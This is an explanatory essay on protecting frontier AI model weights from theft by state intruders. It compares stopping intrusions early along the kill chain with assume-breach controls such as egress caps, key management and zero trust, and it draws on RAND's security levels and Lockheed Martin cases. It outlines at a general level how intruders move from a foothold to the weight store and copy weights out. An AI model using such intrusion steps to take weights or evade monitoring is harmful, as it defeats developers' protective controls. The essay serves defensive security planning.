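# Stopping intrusions early or guarding the model weights after a breach

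## What is being defended, and the steps of an intrusion

The developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, store their model weights as files that a thief could copy. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts text well. The numbers then stay fixed, and running the model means using them to do arithmetic on the user's words. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

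Foreign intelligence services are obvious candidates to steal model weights, and security specialists disagree about how to stop them. Some would concentrate on the first steps of a break-in, while the intruder is still outside or has only just got in. Others assume that somebody is already in the network and would strengthen the defenses against the last steps before the weights leave. Judging between these approaches requires knowing what a thief needs and the order in which they must get it.

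### Why one copy is enough

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the vocabulary in this area, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, besides the weights, needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into, is easier to steal than the weights, and a skilled team might work it out from the weight file itself.

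Theft also removes the developer's controls. When customers use a model through the developer's service, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy, who can also retrain the model for their own purposes. The original stays in place, so nothing is visibly missing, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

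Much of the discussion is about weights because of how they differ from developers' other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how behind the models. These are more valuable than weights in one respect, since a better training method carries over to every later model. But they are worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use them, whereas a weight file gives its holder a working model at once. Techniques are also much harder to contain. A company can gather its weights on guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and experts at the researchers' workshop thought an important one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

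### Terabytes, on many machines

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes. The size helps the defender. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out that nobody can memorise such a file or read it out over the phone. A transfer that big is also harder to hide, but it need not be slow. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours over a connection that carries one gigabit per second.

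The trouble for the defender is that weights in a vault earn nothing. To answer a user, a computer has to hold the weights in working memory. A single AI chip has room for a few hundred gigabytes at most, so operators spread one running copy of a large model over many chips, and they run many copies side by side to serve all their customers. The clusters on which developers train and run the leading models contain hundreds of thousands of chips, according to IAPS. RAND lists five environments that need protection:

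- the training run
- research on the trained model
- the company's own internal use
- the public service
- installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises

Model weights could be stolen from any place where they are used. Keeping them permanently offline would be safer, but most commercial uses depend on the model being available online.

Most uses, however, do not require anyone to read the weights themselves, as RAND points out. Customers want the model's answers, and researchers mostly want to run experiments on it. A developer can serve both through narrow interfaces that return results and never the weights.

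### Seven phases of an intrusion

The usual way to describe a break-in comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the American defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper borrows the idea of a "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Its intrusion kill chain models an intrusion as a sequence of seven phases, each of which the intruder must complete to reach the goal. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the weights of a developer's newest model and has nobody on the inside. The phases would go like this.

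1. *Reconnaissance* is the research and selection of targets. The service reads conference programmes and mailing lists and settles on an engineer who maintains the software that runs the models.
2. *Weaponization* couples a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine, with an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The result is a file ready to send. This happens on the service's own computers, where the developer cannot watch.
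3. *Delivery* brings the file into the target's environment. In the intrusions that Lockheed Martin's response team saw from 2004 to 2010, the commonest routes were email attachments, websites and USB sticks. Here the engineer gets a document attached to what looks like an invitation to speak.
4. *Exploitation* is the moment the intruder's code runs, because of a flaw in an application or the operating system or because the user was talked into running it.
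5. *Installation* puts a backdoor on the machine so that access lasts. The engineer's laptop is now the foothold, the first machine or account inside the organisation that an intruder controls.
6. *Command and control* begins when the laptop contacts a server outside the company and the service's operators start to work on it by hand.
7. *Actions on objectives* covers everything the intruders came to do. Usually that means collecting, encrypting and extracting data, though some only want the machine as a stepping stone to others.

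Parts of the list are dated. An intruder with a stolen password may need neither an exploit nor a trojan, and one who has tampered with a supplier's software gets in through an update that the developer installs itself. RAND catalogues 38 ways of advancing towards the weights, in nine categories, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. A bribed employee starts with access that the service in the example would need six phases to get. The sequence is still a good description of an intrusion from outside, over the network.

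### Inside the last phase

At the end of phase six, the attackers control one laptop. The weights should not be on it, since RAND expects even a modestly protected developer to keep them only on servers. The attackers still have to reach and steal the weights, and the kill chain model groups all of that into a single phase, actions on objectives. For weight theft, it is more useful to divide that phase into five steps.

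The first step is lateral movement, the intruder's spread from the foothold to other machines and accounts. The operators look for credentials on the laptop and for systems that trust it, and they work towards an account with more privileges. Each new machine may need its own small round of exploitation and installation, so the chain partly repeats.

Next the intruders have to reach the weight store, the servers that hold the model weights, or any other copy of the weights, such as one that a research team made for an experiment and forgot. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

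If the developer encrypts the stored weights, the file is useless without the key. A sensible developer keeps the key in a separate key management system, which releases it only to approved people and programs. Intruders then need either the key itself or control of an account or machine that this system trusts.

Next, the intruders can try to decrypt the file themselves or read the weights from the memory of a server that has already decrypted them to answer customers. Confidential computing should prevent the second approach by using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which software is running before it receives any keys.

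Last, they have to copy the weights out. The operators would probably encrypt the data again with their own key, so that the developer's monitoring cannot recognise it, and send it through the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, or a covert channel. IAPS names all three routes. Security people call data leaving a protected network or facility egress.

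The early steps in this sequence are phases one to six, up to and including command and control, when the intruders are either outside or confined to one machine. The last steps are reaching the weight store, obtaining the keys, decrypting the weights and copying them out. Lateral movement falls between the two. A defender who catches intruders there has failed to stop them early but has not yet had to rely on the final barriers. Hutchins and colleagues draw the line earlier. They treat detection at command and control as late, because the intruder's code has already run by then, and they want defenders to catch the next attempt before that point.

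The early steps of an intrusion also vary more than the last ones, because they depend on whether the attacker uses a phishing email, a corrupted supplier or a bribed employee. The last steps are nearly the same in all three cases, although an insider may already have some of the access and could carry a drive out of the building instead of using the network. One exception is an outsider who imitates a model by training another on its answers (distillation), without accessing the weight store.

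### How strong an intruder, and how much protection

How far an intruder gets along this path depends on their resources. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level for the defender, SL1 to SL5. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- |
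| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
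| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

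The intelligence service in the example belongs in OC4, or in OC5 if its government makes this theft one of its handful of top priorities. The strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer cannot count on being overlooked. The budgets also understate what a state can do, because they cover only the specific operation and exclude infrastructure and undisclosed software flaws that the state has already paid for.

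The levels describe outcomes, and for each one RAND also lists benchmark measures. It regards these as estimated minimum requirements, so a developer could complete every item and still fall short. RAND deliberately worded the SL5 list more weakly than the others, and in 2024 it judged that level impossible to achieve for the time being. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the report. In its reply, Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, while OpenAI pointed to its several layers of protection.

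Attackers at the bottom of the scale may be becoming more capable as well. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI capabilities as of April 2026 made offensive techniques much more accessible than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. If so, headcount and budget are less reliable guides to what a small group can do than when the classes were drawn up.

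### The two positions

Early disruption means preventing an intrusion, or detecting and evicting the intruder before they spread beyond their first foothold. People who favour it would put additional staff and money into filtering what reaches employees, fixing software flaws quickly, monitoring laptops and accounts, and learning from every failed attempt. Their basic argument, which Hutchins and colleagues built on the seven phases, is that an intruder has to complete every phase, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

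Last-step protection means controls on the final steps of a theft, which are reaching the weights, decrypting them and copying them out. Its supporters follow the principle of "assume breach", meaning that defences must hold even if an intruder already controls part of the network. They would let fewer people and programs access the weights, guard the decryption keys more tightly and cap egress, the amount of data that leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an intruder cannot have taken more than 10 GB, whatever their method. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to stretch the time that covert copying takes from minutes and hours to days and years.

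Few people hold either view strictly. Hutchins and colleagues' table of defences also covers the last phase, with audit logs to detect the intruder, decoy systems to mislead them and "quality of service", the throttling of network traffic, to slow them down. Such throttling is similar to an egress cap. RAND's lowest levels have a separate category for the weights, but they also include multifactor authentication, regular software updates and email security tools, which mostly work against the first steps.

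The argument is about where to spend additional resources. RAND consulted security specialists from government, industry and the AI companies, who agreed more on which measures belonged at each security level than on which measures mattered most. Their opinions diverged further at higher levels. A developer near SL3 with a fixed budget still has to choose between another team to monitor laptops and another year of engineering on the servers that hold the weights.

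## The case for stopping intrusions early

When Hutchins and colleagues wrote their paper, most companies responded to break-ins only after an intruder had compromised a machine. A response team then looked for the flaw that had let the intruder in and fixed it. Hutchins and colleagues considered this inadequate against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for well-funded, trained groups that run campaigns lasting several years. Such a group comes back after the repair, perhaps with an exploit that no software vendor knows about yet.

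Defenders commonly believed, as Howard recalls in *Kill chain models* (2022), that an attacker had to be lucky only once while the defender had to be right all the time. The Lockheed Martin paper argued the opposite. IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011) quotes Lockheed Martin's security chief, Chandra McMahon, as saying that "the attacker has to be correct every step of the way".

### Five premises

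The argument for stopping intrusions early is that an intruder must complete every phase, so one effective block defeats the attempt. A further premise is that intruders who keep coming back reuse their tools and servers, because building new ones each time would cost too much. Each attempt that defenders observe therefore improves their defence against the next. Preventing a compromise also leaves less risk than cleaning one up.

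If all of this is right, an intruder's persistence works against them. The paper concludes that such aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders", provided that defenders add countermeasures faster than the intruder changes methods.

The claim that an intruder must finish the sequence is close to true by definition. The claim about reusing tools is economic, and Hutchins and colleagues give no figures for it, leaving the intruders' costs and benefits to later research. They give two reasons why prevention is better. First, an infected laptop may leave the company's network, and the response team can then do little about it. Second, a team that studies only what happens after the exploit runs collects fewer clues, so the intruder could get past it next time with a different backdoor and installer.

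### Learning from attempts that fail

The paper's unit of learning is the indicator, any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as an email address or a server's network address. Computed indicators, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file), are derived from data in the incident. Behavioural indicators combine the other two types to describe how the intruder works. For example, a group might start with a backdoor that sends a certain pattern of traffic to a certain address, then replace it with another program once access is secure.

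Analysts find an indicator, build it into their detection tools and wait for a match. Investigating the match usually turns up more indicators, and the cycle starts again.

How much defenders learn from an intrusion depends on analysing the whole chain, including the parts they did not see. If they catch an intruder at command and control, the five earlier phases must already have succeeded, and analysts have to reconstruct them to be able to block the same delivery route next time. If they stop an email at delivery, they should still take the attachment apart to see what it would have installed. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover an unknown exploit inside. In March the intruder sends the same exploit in new packaging through new servers and gets past the defences that worked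 in December, but at least one later block still holds. By June the defenders have detection and blocks in place from weaponization to command and control.

Some indicators are much more useful than others. In *Security Intelligence*, a series of posts for the security training institute SANS, Cloppert compares a forged sender address with an open mail relay, a badly configured server that forwards anybody's email. An intruder can change the forged address "on a whim". Finding another relay that nobody else uses takes more work, so the relay is the better indicator. He also warns that an attacking network address may belong to a legitimate site, in which case blocking it also blocks innocent traffic.

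### The matrix of defensive actions

Defenders plan their spending by listing what they can do at each phase. Hutchins and colleagues take six verbs from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Their matrix is below, with the product names put into plain words.

| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
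| Reconnaissance | Website statistics | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponization | Intrusion detection on the network | Intrusion prevention on the network | | | |
| Delivery | Alert employees | Web filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Message queue | |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Software patch | Blocking code from running in data memory | | |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confining a program to part of the system | Antivirus | | |
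| Command and control | Intrusion detection on the network | Firewall rules | Intrusion prevention on the network | Tarpit | Redirecting the backdoor's call |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Traffic throttling | Decoy system |

A tarpit answers the intruder's connection but keeps it very slow. The "destroy" column is empty. The table includes weaponization even though it happens on the intruder's own computers. Cloppert explains that it leaves traces in the delivered file, such as the way the intruder has hidden the malicious code.

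The paper recommends filling every row, including the last, and says that "completeness equates to resiliency". An intruder with a brand-new exploit still fails if they use it with an old server that the defenders already block. With every row filled, the intruder has to change everything at once. Howard gives the example of Sandworm, a hacking group, and imagines its attack sequence as having 100 steps. If the defender has countermeasures for all of them, a never-before-seen exploit at step 37 gains the group nothing. The example assumes a lot, because the defender has to know the other 99 steps and have working blocks for them. The chance that several imperfect blocks together stop an intruder depends on whether they tend to fail at the same time.

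Even so, the paper calls it "essential" to move detection and blocking to earlier phases. Actions on objectives is the only row of its matrix with nothing under "deny", meaning the paper lists no way to refuse an intruder access to the data.

### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's evidence is a case from Lockheed Martin's response team. On 3 March 2009 the team noticed a suspicious attachment in an email about an aerospace conference. The sender posed as a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and wrote to just five people, all of whom had received similar emails before. The attachment was a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software. Adobe had documented the flaw on 19 February but did not issue a patch until 10 March, so patching could not have helped. The file contained a hidden installer for a backdoor and a harmless PDF to show the reader. The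 harmless PDF was an exact copy of a document on the institute's website, from which the analysts learned something about the intruder's reconnaissance.

A second email came the next day, about a missile defence conference. The subject, the recipients and the network address it came through were different. But the sender's email address, the exploit, the installer, the method and key used to hide it, and the server that the backdoor would contact were all the same, so the team could block the email.

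The email of 23 March had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file attached. Its sender and recipients were new, and it exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May. But the email came through the same network address as the one on 4 March, and the intruder had hidden the installer with the same method, though with a different key. The installer, the backdoor and its server had not changed. These similarities were enough for Lockheed Martin to stop the attempt at the delivery stage.

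This is a good demonstration that reuse can give away an unknown exploit. But the evidence is three emails from one campaign, described by the people who caught them, and we can't tell from it how many other emails got through unnoticed. The intruder was also fairly careless. The key that hid the installer was eight bits long, so it had at most 256 possible values, and the intruder used the same server for all three attempts when they could have used different ones.

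### The intrusion that followed the SecurID theft

Two years later, a different kind of intruder got into Lockheed Martin. In March 2011 the security company RSA told its customers that attackers had taken information about SecurID, its system of small tokens that generate changing login codes for employees. RSA said the information did not allow a successful direct attack on its customers but could make SecurID less effective "as part of a broader attack".

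The broader attack came within about two months. On 28 May Lockheed Martin (2011) announced that it had detected a "significant and tenacious attack" "almost immediately" on 21 May, and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. In June RSA confirmed in a letter that the information taken in March had been used in the attack. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) reprints the letter, which cites Lockheed Martin for the claim that the attack failed.

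The most detailed description of the attack comes from Steve Adegbite, then Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity, in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including the SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said, because the team first took the intruder for a new person in the department. Then the supposed colleague started pulling out data in stages that had nothing to do with their work. Lockheed Martin's data leak prevention system could refuse access even to authenticated users who had no valid reason for it, and Adegbite says that no information was lost.

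"Almost missed it" is hard to reconcile with "almost immediately". The two accounts may describe different events, since Adegbite dates his only to around May or early June 2011 and says there was at least one other attempt at about that time. Either way, Lockheed Martin is the only source for the claim that nothing got out.

If Adegbite's account is right, the alarms in the kill chain's best-known success went off late, when the intruder was already logged in and collecting data. His emphasis also differs from the paper's. He said he could "still defend the doors" but would not put all his effort there, and that the goal was to keep intruders from reaching step seven and carrying data out. Two of the measures he credits, noticing a user who asks for unrelated data and refusing them that data, are close to what others would call last-step protection.

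The Lockheed Martin case does support the premise about cleaning up. The company reset every user's password, added a layer of security to its remote login and replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Replacing the tokens took two weeks under emergency conditions, IEEE Spectrum's *RSA tries to quell customer anger by offering new security tokens* reports. Lockheed did all this even though, by its own account, the intruders stole nothing.

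The Lockheed Martin case is less flattering as an example of learning from earlier attempts. Rick Moy, the head of the testing company NSS Labs, complained that Lockheed Martin had slightly over two months after RSA's warning to deal with its tokens and "chose to do very little". ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported his complaint without a reply from the company. Some of the fault may be RSA's. IEEE Spectrum notes that RSA had not disclosed enough for customers to assess their own risk, and it is hard to build a defence on a warning without usable indicators.

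### Intruders who bring no malware

The partner's login also illustrates a criticism of the kill chain, that an intruder with working credentials can skip several phases. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, called the model "completely malware-focused" and said it reinforces an old habit of defending the perimeter. In his view, the first six steps take relatively little time, while the seventh can take months and thousands of small actions. He advised defenders who must use the model to concentrate on that last step and look for changes in how users and computers behave. His company, LightCyber, worked in that field, so he had a commercial reason to give this advice, but it fits the Lockheed Martin intrusion rather well.

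Infosecurity Magazine's *Fixating on the Kill Chain Model is Misleading* also objects that the kill chain deals almost exclusively with what happens before an attacker gets past the perimeter. CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?* points out that attackers often skip or combine steps, particularly early ones, which leaves defenders less time to notice them. Malone's *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (2016) quotes a talk on insider threats at the FBI in which Patrick Reidy said the model is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An academic work, *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues that the kill chain shapes what practitioners perceive as dangerous.

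Some of this criticism is aimed at the popular diagram more than at the paper, which has a row for the last phase. Engel also overstates the problem when he says that security staff cannot directly address the first three steps, since Lockheed Martin stopped the email of 23 March at the third, delivery. Mason (2014), in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*, concedes that the model covers external attacks and that its seventh phase is broad, but argues that teams can adapt it. A dishonest employee also does reconnaissance, exploits weak controls and acts on objectives, and Mason has seen teams divide the seventh phase into smaller steps. He finds the model useful for exposing gaps, since a company that maps its tools to the phases may discover that it can detect intruders only at the seventh.

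These are fair replies, but they support the model more than the premise. An intruder must still complete every step, though a stolen login leaves only about three: choosing the target, logging in and acting. The defender loses most of the middle rows of the matrix, and a bribed employee removes the login step as well.

### Intruders who can afford new tools

The argument depends most on intruders reusing their tools and methods, because otherwise defenders learn little from a failed attempt that would help them stop the next one. If an intruder rented new servers for each victim, wrote a new backdoor and hid it in a new way, nothing in Lockheed Martin's list of indicators from March 2009 would match. Howard concedes that simple indicators are short-lived, and says that by the time security teams had deployed countermeasures, the intruders had probably already moved on.

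His remedy is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruder behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE first released in 2013. It records tactics (why an intruder does something), techniques (how) and each group's procedures. An intruder can change servers in minutes, but a group that always steals administrators' passwords in the same way would have to retrain its people to change its method. Howard writes that groups do not often overhaul their methods, so it does little harm that MITRE updates the catalogue only every few months. A company that has seen few attempts of its own, as may be true of a young AI developer, can also use the catalogue to learn from attacks on others.

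Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders reuse tools and other resources because an intrusion would not be worth the cost otherwise. That is plausible for a group working through a long list of defence contractors. It is much less so for one of RAND's OC5 operations, which has ample money and a single target that the government cares about more than almost anything else, and these are the intruders most likely to get the weights. The premise may also be getting weaker for other intruders if AI agents make it cheap to write a new tool for every attempt, as the findings of Sperisen and colleagues on novices would suggest.

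### Machines that the defender cannot watch

Laptops and servers can run software that reports suspicious activity to the security team, but the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of a network usually cannot. The matrix rows for exploitation and installation depend almost entirely on tools that run on the machine under attack, so patching is almost the only defense in those rows that works on a router.

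Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, got into American telecommunications companies through unpatched Cisco devices at the network's edge, according to WWT's *RSA One Year Later*. It then spread using custom malware and tools already present on the systems. The group built encrypted relays out of legitimate protocols, which made its traffic look normal, and stayed undetected for months. WWT sells security products and did not investigate the intrusions, so its account deserves some caution.

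Prompt patching would have closed that entrance, and it is one of the cheaper early defences. But patching alone is not enough, because Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, finds that intruders often exploit flaws before a patch exists. If an intruder is on an unmonitored device, the earliest sign may be their first contact with a machine the defender monitors, and by then they are already moving through the network.

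### Early deception and early eviction

Defenders have two further replies that don't depend on recognising the intruder's tools. One is deception. Hutchins and colleagues list it for the last two phases, where a defender can redirect a backdoor's call to a harmless server or set up a decoy system, but defenders need not wait that long. A company can leave a fake password on an engineer's laptop, or a fake server near the remote-access gateway. No employee has a reason to use either, so anyone who does is almost certainly an intruder. Decoys work whether the intruder came in with malware, a stolen login or a flaw in a router, but they only catch people who look around. They would miss a bribed engineer who knows exactly where the weights are kept.

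The other reply is to accept some compromises and remove the intruder quickly. Cloppert points out that a compromise does not necessarily lead to command and control, or command and control to theft. Defenders may already block the server that a backdoor reports to, perhaps because they found its address in an earlier failed attempt. The intruder then has a program running on a laptop but cannot send it instructions. The time defenders have varies a lot. Cloppert has seen groups of intruders respond so quickly that they seemed to work in shifts. The months of activity that Engel describes in the seventh phase would give defenders longer, although the intruder has usually moved on from the foothold by then.

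Fast eviction is disruptive for the defender too. A week after detecting the attack of May 2011, Lockheed Martin was working around the clock to restore its own employees' access to the network. A security team that does this for every odd login will soon lose the company's support, so it waits until it is surer, which gives the intruder more time. That delay can be decisive when the intruder is after model weights, because copying them may take only a few hours, and a developer can't replace a stolen model the way it can replace stolen tokens and passwords.

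## What assuming breach means and what it implies

Evicting intruders quickly only helps if defenders notice them before the weights are stolen. No security team can guarantee that every time, so many plan as though they have already missed an intruder, a rule known as "assume breach".

The latest official wording comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that also advises on protecting government networks. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) tells defenders to work "under the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". It also tells them to refuse access unless a rule allows it, closely check every user, device and request, and keep monitoring for suspicious activity.

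This leaves open how much the intruder controls. CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, goes furthest, writing that the principles behind this approach "assume the entire network is compromised". If that included the system that holds the decryption keys and the one that decides who may log in, intruders could grant themselves access, and defenders would have no trusted system to plan around. To be usable, the rule has to specify what the intruder controls and what the defender still trusts.

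### One laptop and five ideas

Suppose, as before, that a foreign intelligence service controls an engineer's laptop and its saved logins without the developer's knowledge. People often confuse assuming breach with four other ideas, each of which would lead the developer to treat the laptop differently.

| Idea | What kind of idea it is | What the developer would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume breach | A planning rule | Design the weight servers so that whoever controls this laptop still cannot copy the weights |
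| Breach is inevitable | A forecast | Go looking for the laptop that somebody must have compromised by now |
| Zero trust | An architecture | Check the engineer, the laptop and the request every time the laptop asks for something |
| Prevention is useless | A judgement about effectiveness | Stop paying to patch and monitor laptops |
| Defence in depth | A way of arranging defences | Put several barriers between the laptop and the weights, in case one fails |

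NSA itself has mixed the rule with the forecast. Its *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) defines assume breach almost exactly as the agency does now, but also says the model assumes a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". CISA's short notice about the document, *NSA Releases Guidance on Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), repeats the forecast but leaves out the definition.

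A developer has reason to plan for a breach if it believes that an unnoticed intruder is a real possibility and that the loss of its weights would be permanent. This applies even to a young AI company whose network is probably clean, just as building codes require fire doors in buildings that will probably never burn. Predicting that an intruder is already inside is also useful because it prompts people to look. RAND's list for SL3 includes frequent "compromise assessment", a search for signs that somebody is already inside, and at SL4 the search is continuous on every device with access.

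*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, the US standards agency, gives the standard definition of zero trust. It describes a collection of ideas for deciding each access request accurately, and with the least privilege the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Zero trust therefore assumes breach, but a developer can adopt either without much of the other. An egress cap limits an intruder who is already inside without checking anybody's identity. And a developer could check every request carefully under a policy that lets any researcher download the weights. An intruder could then steal the model through one researcher's laptop, even if every check worked.

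The official texts still leave a role for prevention. NSA recommends strong multifactor authentication partly because it makes passwords harder to steal. In 2026 it wrote that the zero-trust mindset "augments traditional perimeter-based security models", although the same document's summary contrasts zero trust with "relying on perimeter defenses", which could wrongly suggest that one replaces the other. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero-trust and perimeter-based security. Patching laptops is worthwhile even if the weights would stay safe after one was compromised, because each intruder kept out is one fewer to test the later defences.

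Assuming breach is most closely related to defence in depth. Howard describes the older form of defence in depth as buying several tools, each to take over when the one before it fails, until the budget is spent. Those tools may all guard the perimeter of the same network. NSA criticises such perimeter defences, made of "multiple layers of disjointed security technologies". Three layers of email filtering don't stop an intruder who already controls a laptop. A developer that assumes breach has to ask which layers remain once that intruder is past the first few, and whether they could all fail for the same reason.

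### How the idea became official guidance

The idea predates the term "zero trust". Rose and colleagues trace it to "black core", a US Defense Department strategy for securing individual transactions instead of the network's edge, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the weakness of relying on a single static barrier around a large network.

John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust". His paper *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) criticized an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, "with a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy center", because anyone who gets through the shell can reach everything inside.

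His main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software for credit bureaus and had access to their clients' passwords. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in losses. The credit bureaus never noticed. One of their customers, Ford's car-loan business, found the fraud after checking its bills and hearing complaints from consumers. A single case chosen for effect doesn't show how common such crimes are, but it does show that someone can use valid logins for two years without the victims knowing.

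Kindervag advised security staff to "assume that all traffic is threat traffic" until they had verified it, to give people only the access they need, and to inspect and log everything on the internal network as well as at the edge. He never uses the phrase "assume breach", but much of his practical advice is about watching the internal network, where lateral movement takes place. Forrester later shortened the idea to a slogan, which its *A Look Back At Zero Trust* gives as "Never trust, always verify".

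Kindervag's paper came out in the same year that Google announced a break-in by the Chinese government. RAND describes the campaign, known as Operation Aurora, as a targeted phishing operation that compromised trade secrets of leading American companies. Google afterwards rebuilt the way its employees reach internal systems, in a programme called BeyondCorp. Access now depended on who the employee was and the state of their device, rather than on being connected to the office network. Microsoft later made "assume breach" one of the three principles of its zero-trust guidance, alongside explicit verification and least-privilege access.

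Government guidance followed in 2020, when Rose and colleagues wrote that machines on a network should always act "as if an attacker is present". A presidential order then required federal agencies to adopt zero-trust architecture. CISA published a model for measuring their progress in September 2021 and replaced it in April 2023, according to the cover of CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023). NSA's primer, published on 14 January 2026, wrongly dates the second version to January 2022. The primer introduces guidelines that break the first target of the Defense Department's zero-trust strategy into 91 activities. None of this binds private AI developers, though RAND measures them against CISA's model.

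### What a check at every request can stop

Rose and colleagues compare an older network to an airport. Passengers pass one checkpoint, and after that the airport trusts everyone in the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, which shrinks the trusted area behind it.

Roughly, if the engineer's laptop asks for a file, a gateway in front of the file, the "policy enforcement point", holds the connection and passes the request to the "policy engine", the program that decides whether to allow it. The engine takes into account who the user is, whether the laptop belongs to the company and has its patches, the time and place, and how the user has behaved recently. If it approves, another component opens a connection with credentials for that session and can close it if something changes. The laptop needs separate permission for each file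 server.

NSA's 2021 document works through three cases, which stop the intruder at quite different points:

- A thief has an employee's password but uses their own computer. The system does not recognise the device and refuses the login. This is an early block, before there is any foothold.
- A supplier's product arrives with malicious code in a routine update. The code is now inside, but the network refuses connections to addresses that are not on its list, so the code probably cannot contact the people who planted it. That is a block at command and control.
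- An intruder controls an employee's device, as in the laptop example. They can pass as both the user and the device, so the checks let them in. But the network is divided into segments that limit what they can see and where they can move, policy limits the data they can open, and encryption may limit what they can do with it.

NSA concedes that "a level of compromise occurs" in the last case, but claims that the damage is limited and that defenders respond much faster. The scenarios are hypothetical, and NSA gives no measurements for them.

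Zero trust therefore does not belong to either side of the argument about where to spend. The 91 activities show this too. By a count of the primer's headings, 27 of them concern users and devices, including multifactor authentication and patching, and 17 concern data. The rest deal with applications, networks, automation and monitoring. The number of activities is a poor guide to spending, since one may cost more than ten others. Howard, a strong advocate of stopping intruders along the kill chain, also includes zero trust among his four basic strategies, though he compares it to eating your vegetables.

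These checks may not protect the weights. SecurityWeek's account of the NIST guidance points out that some rules decide quickly but could miss an attack that stays within the user's normal role. Rules that take account of the user's recent requests have a better chance of catching it. If the engineer's job includes reading the full weights, a request for them from the hijacked laptop looks routine. The policy engine, which is part of the control plane that administers other systems, is also a target because an intruder who can change its rules does not need to get around them. NSA adds that administrators may grow tired of refusing everything by default and assuming a breach every day.

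### What RAND tells defenders to assume

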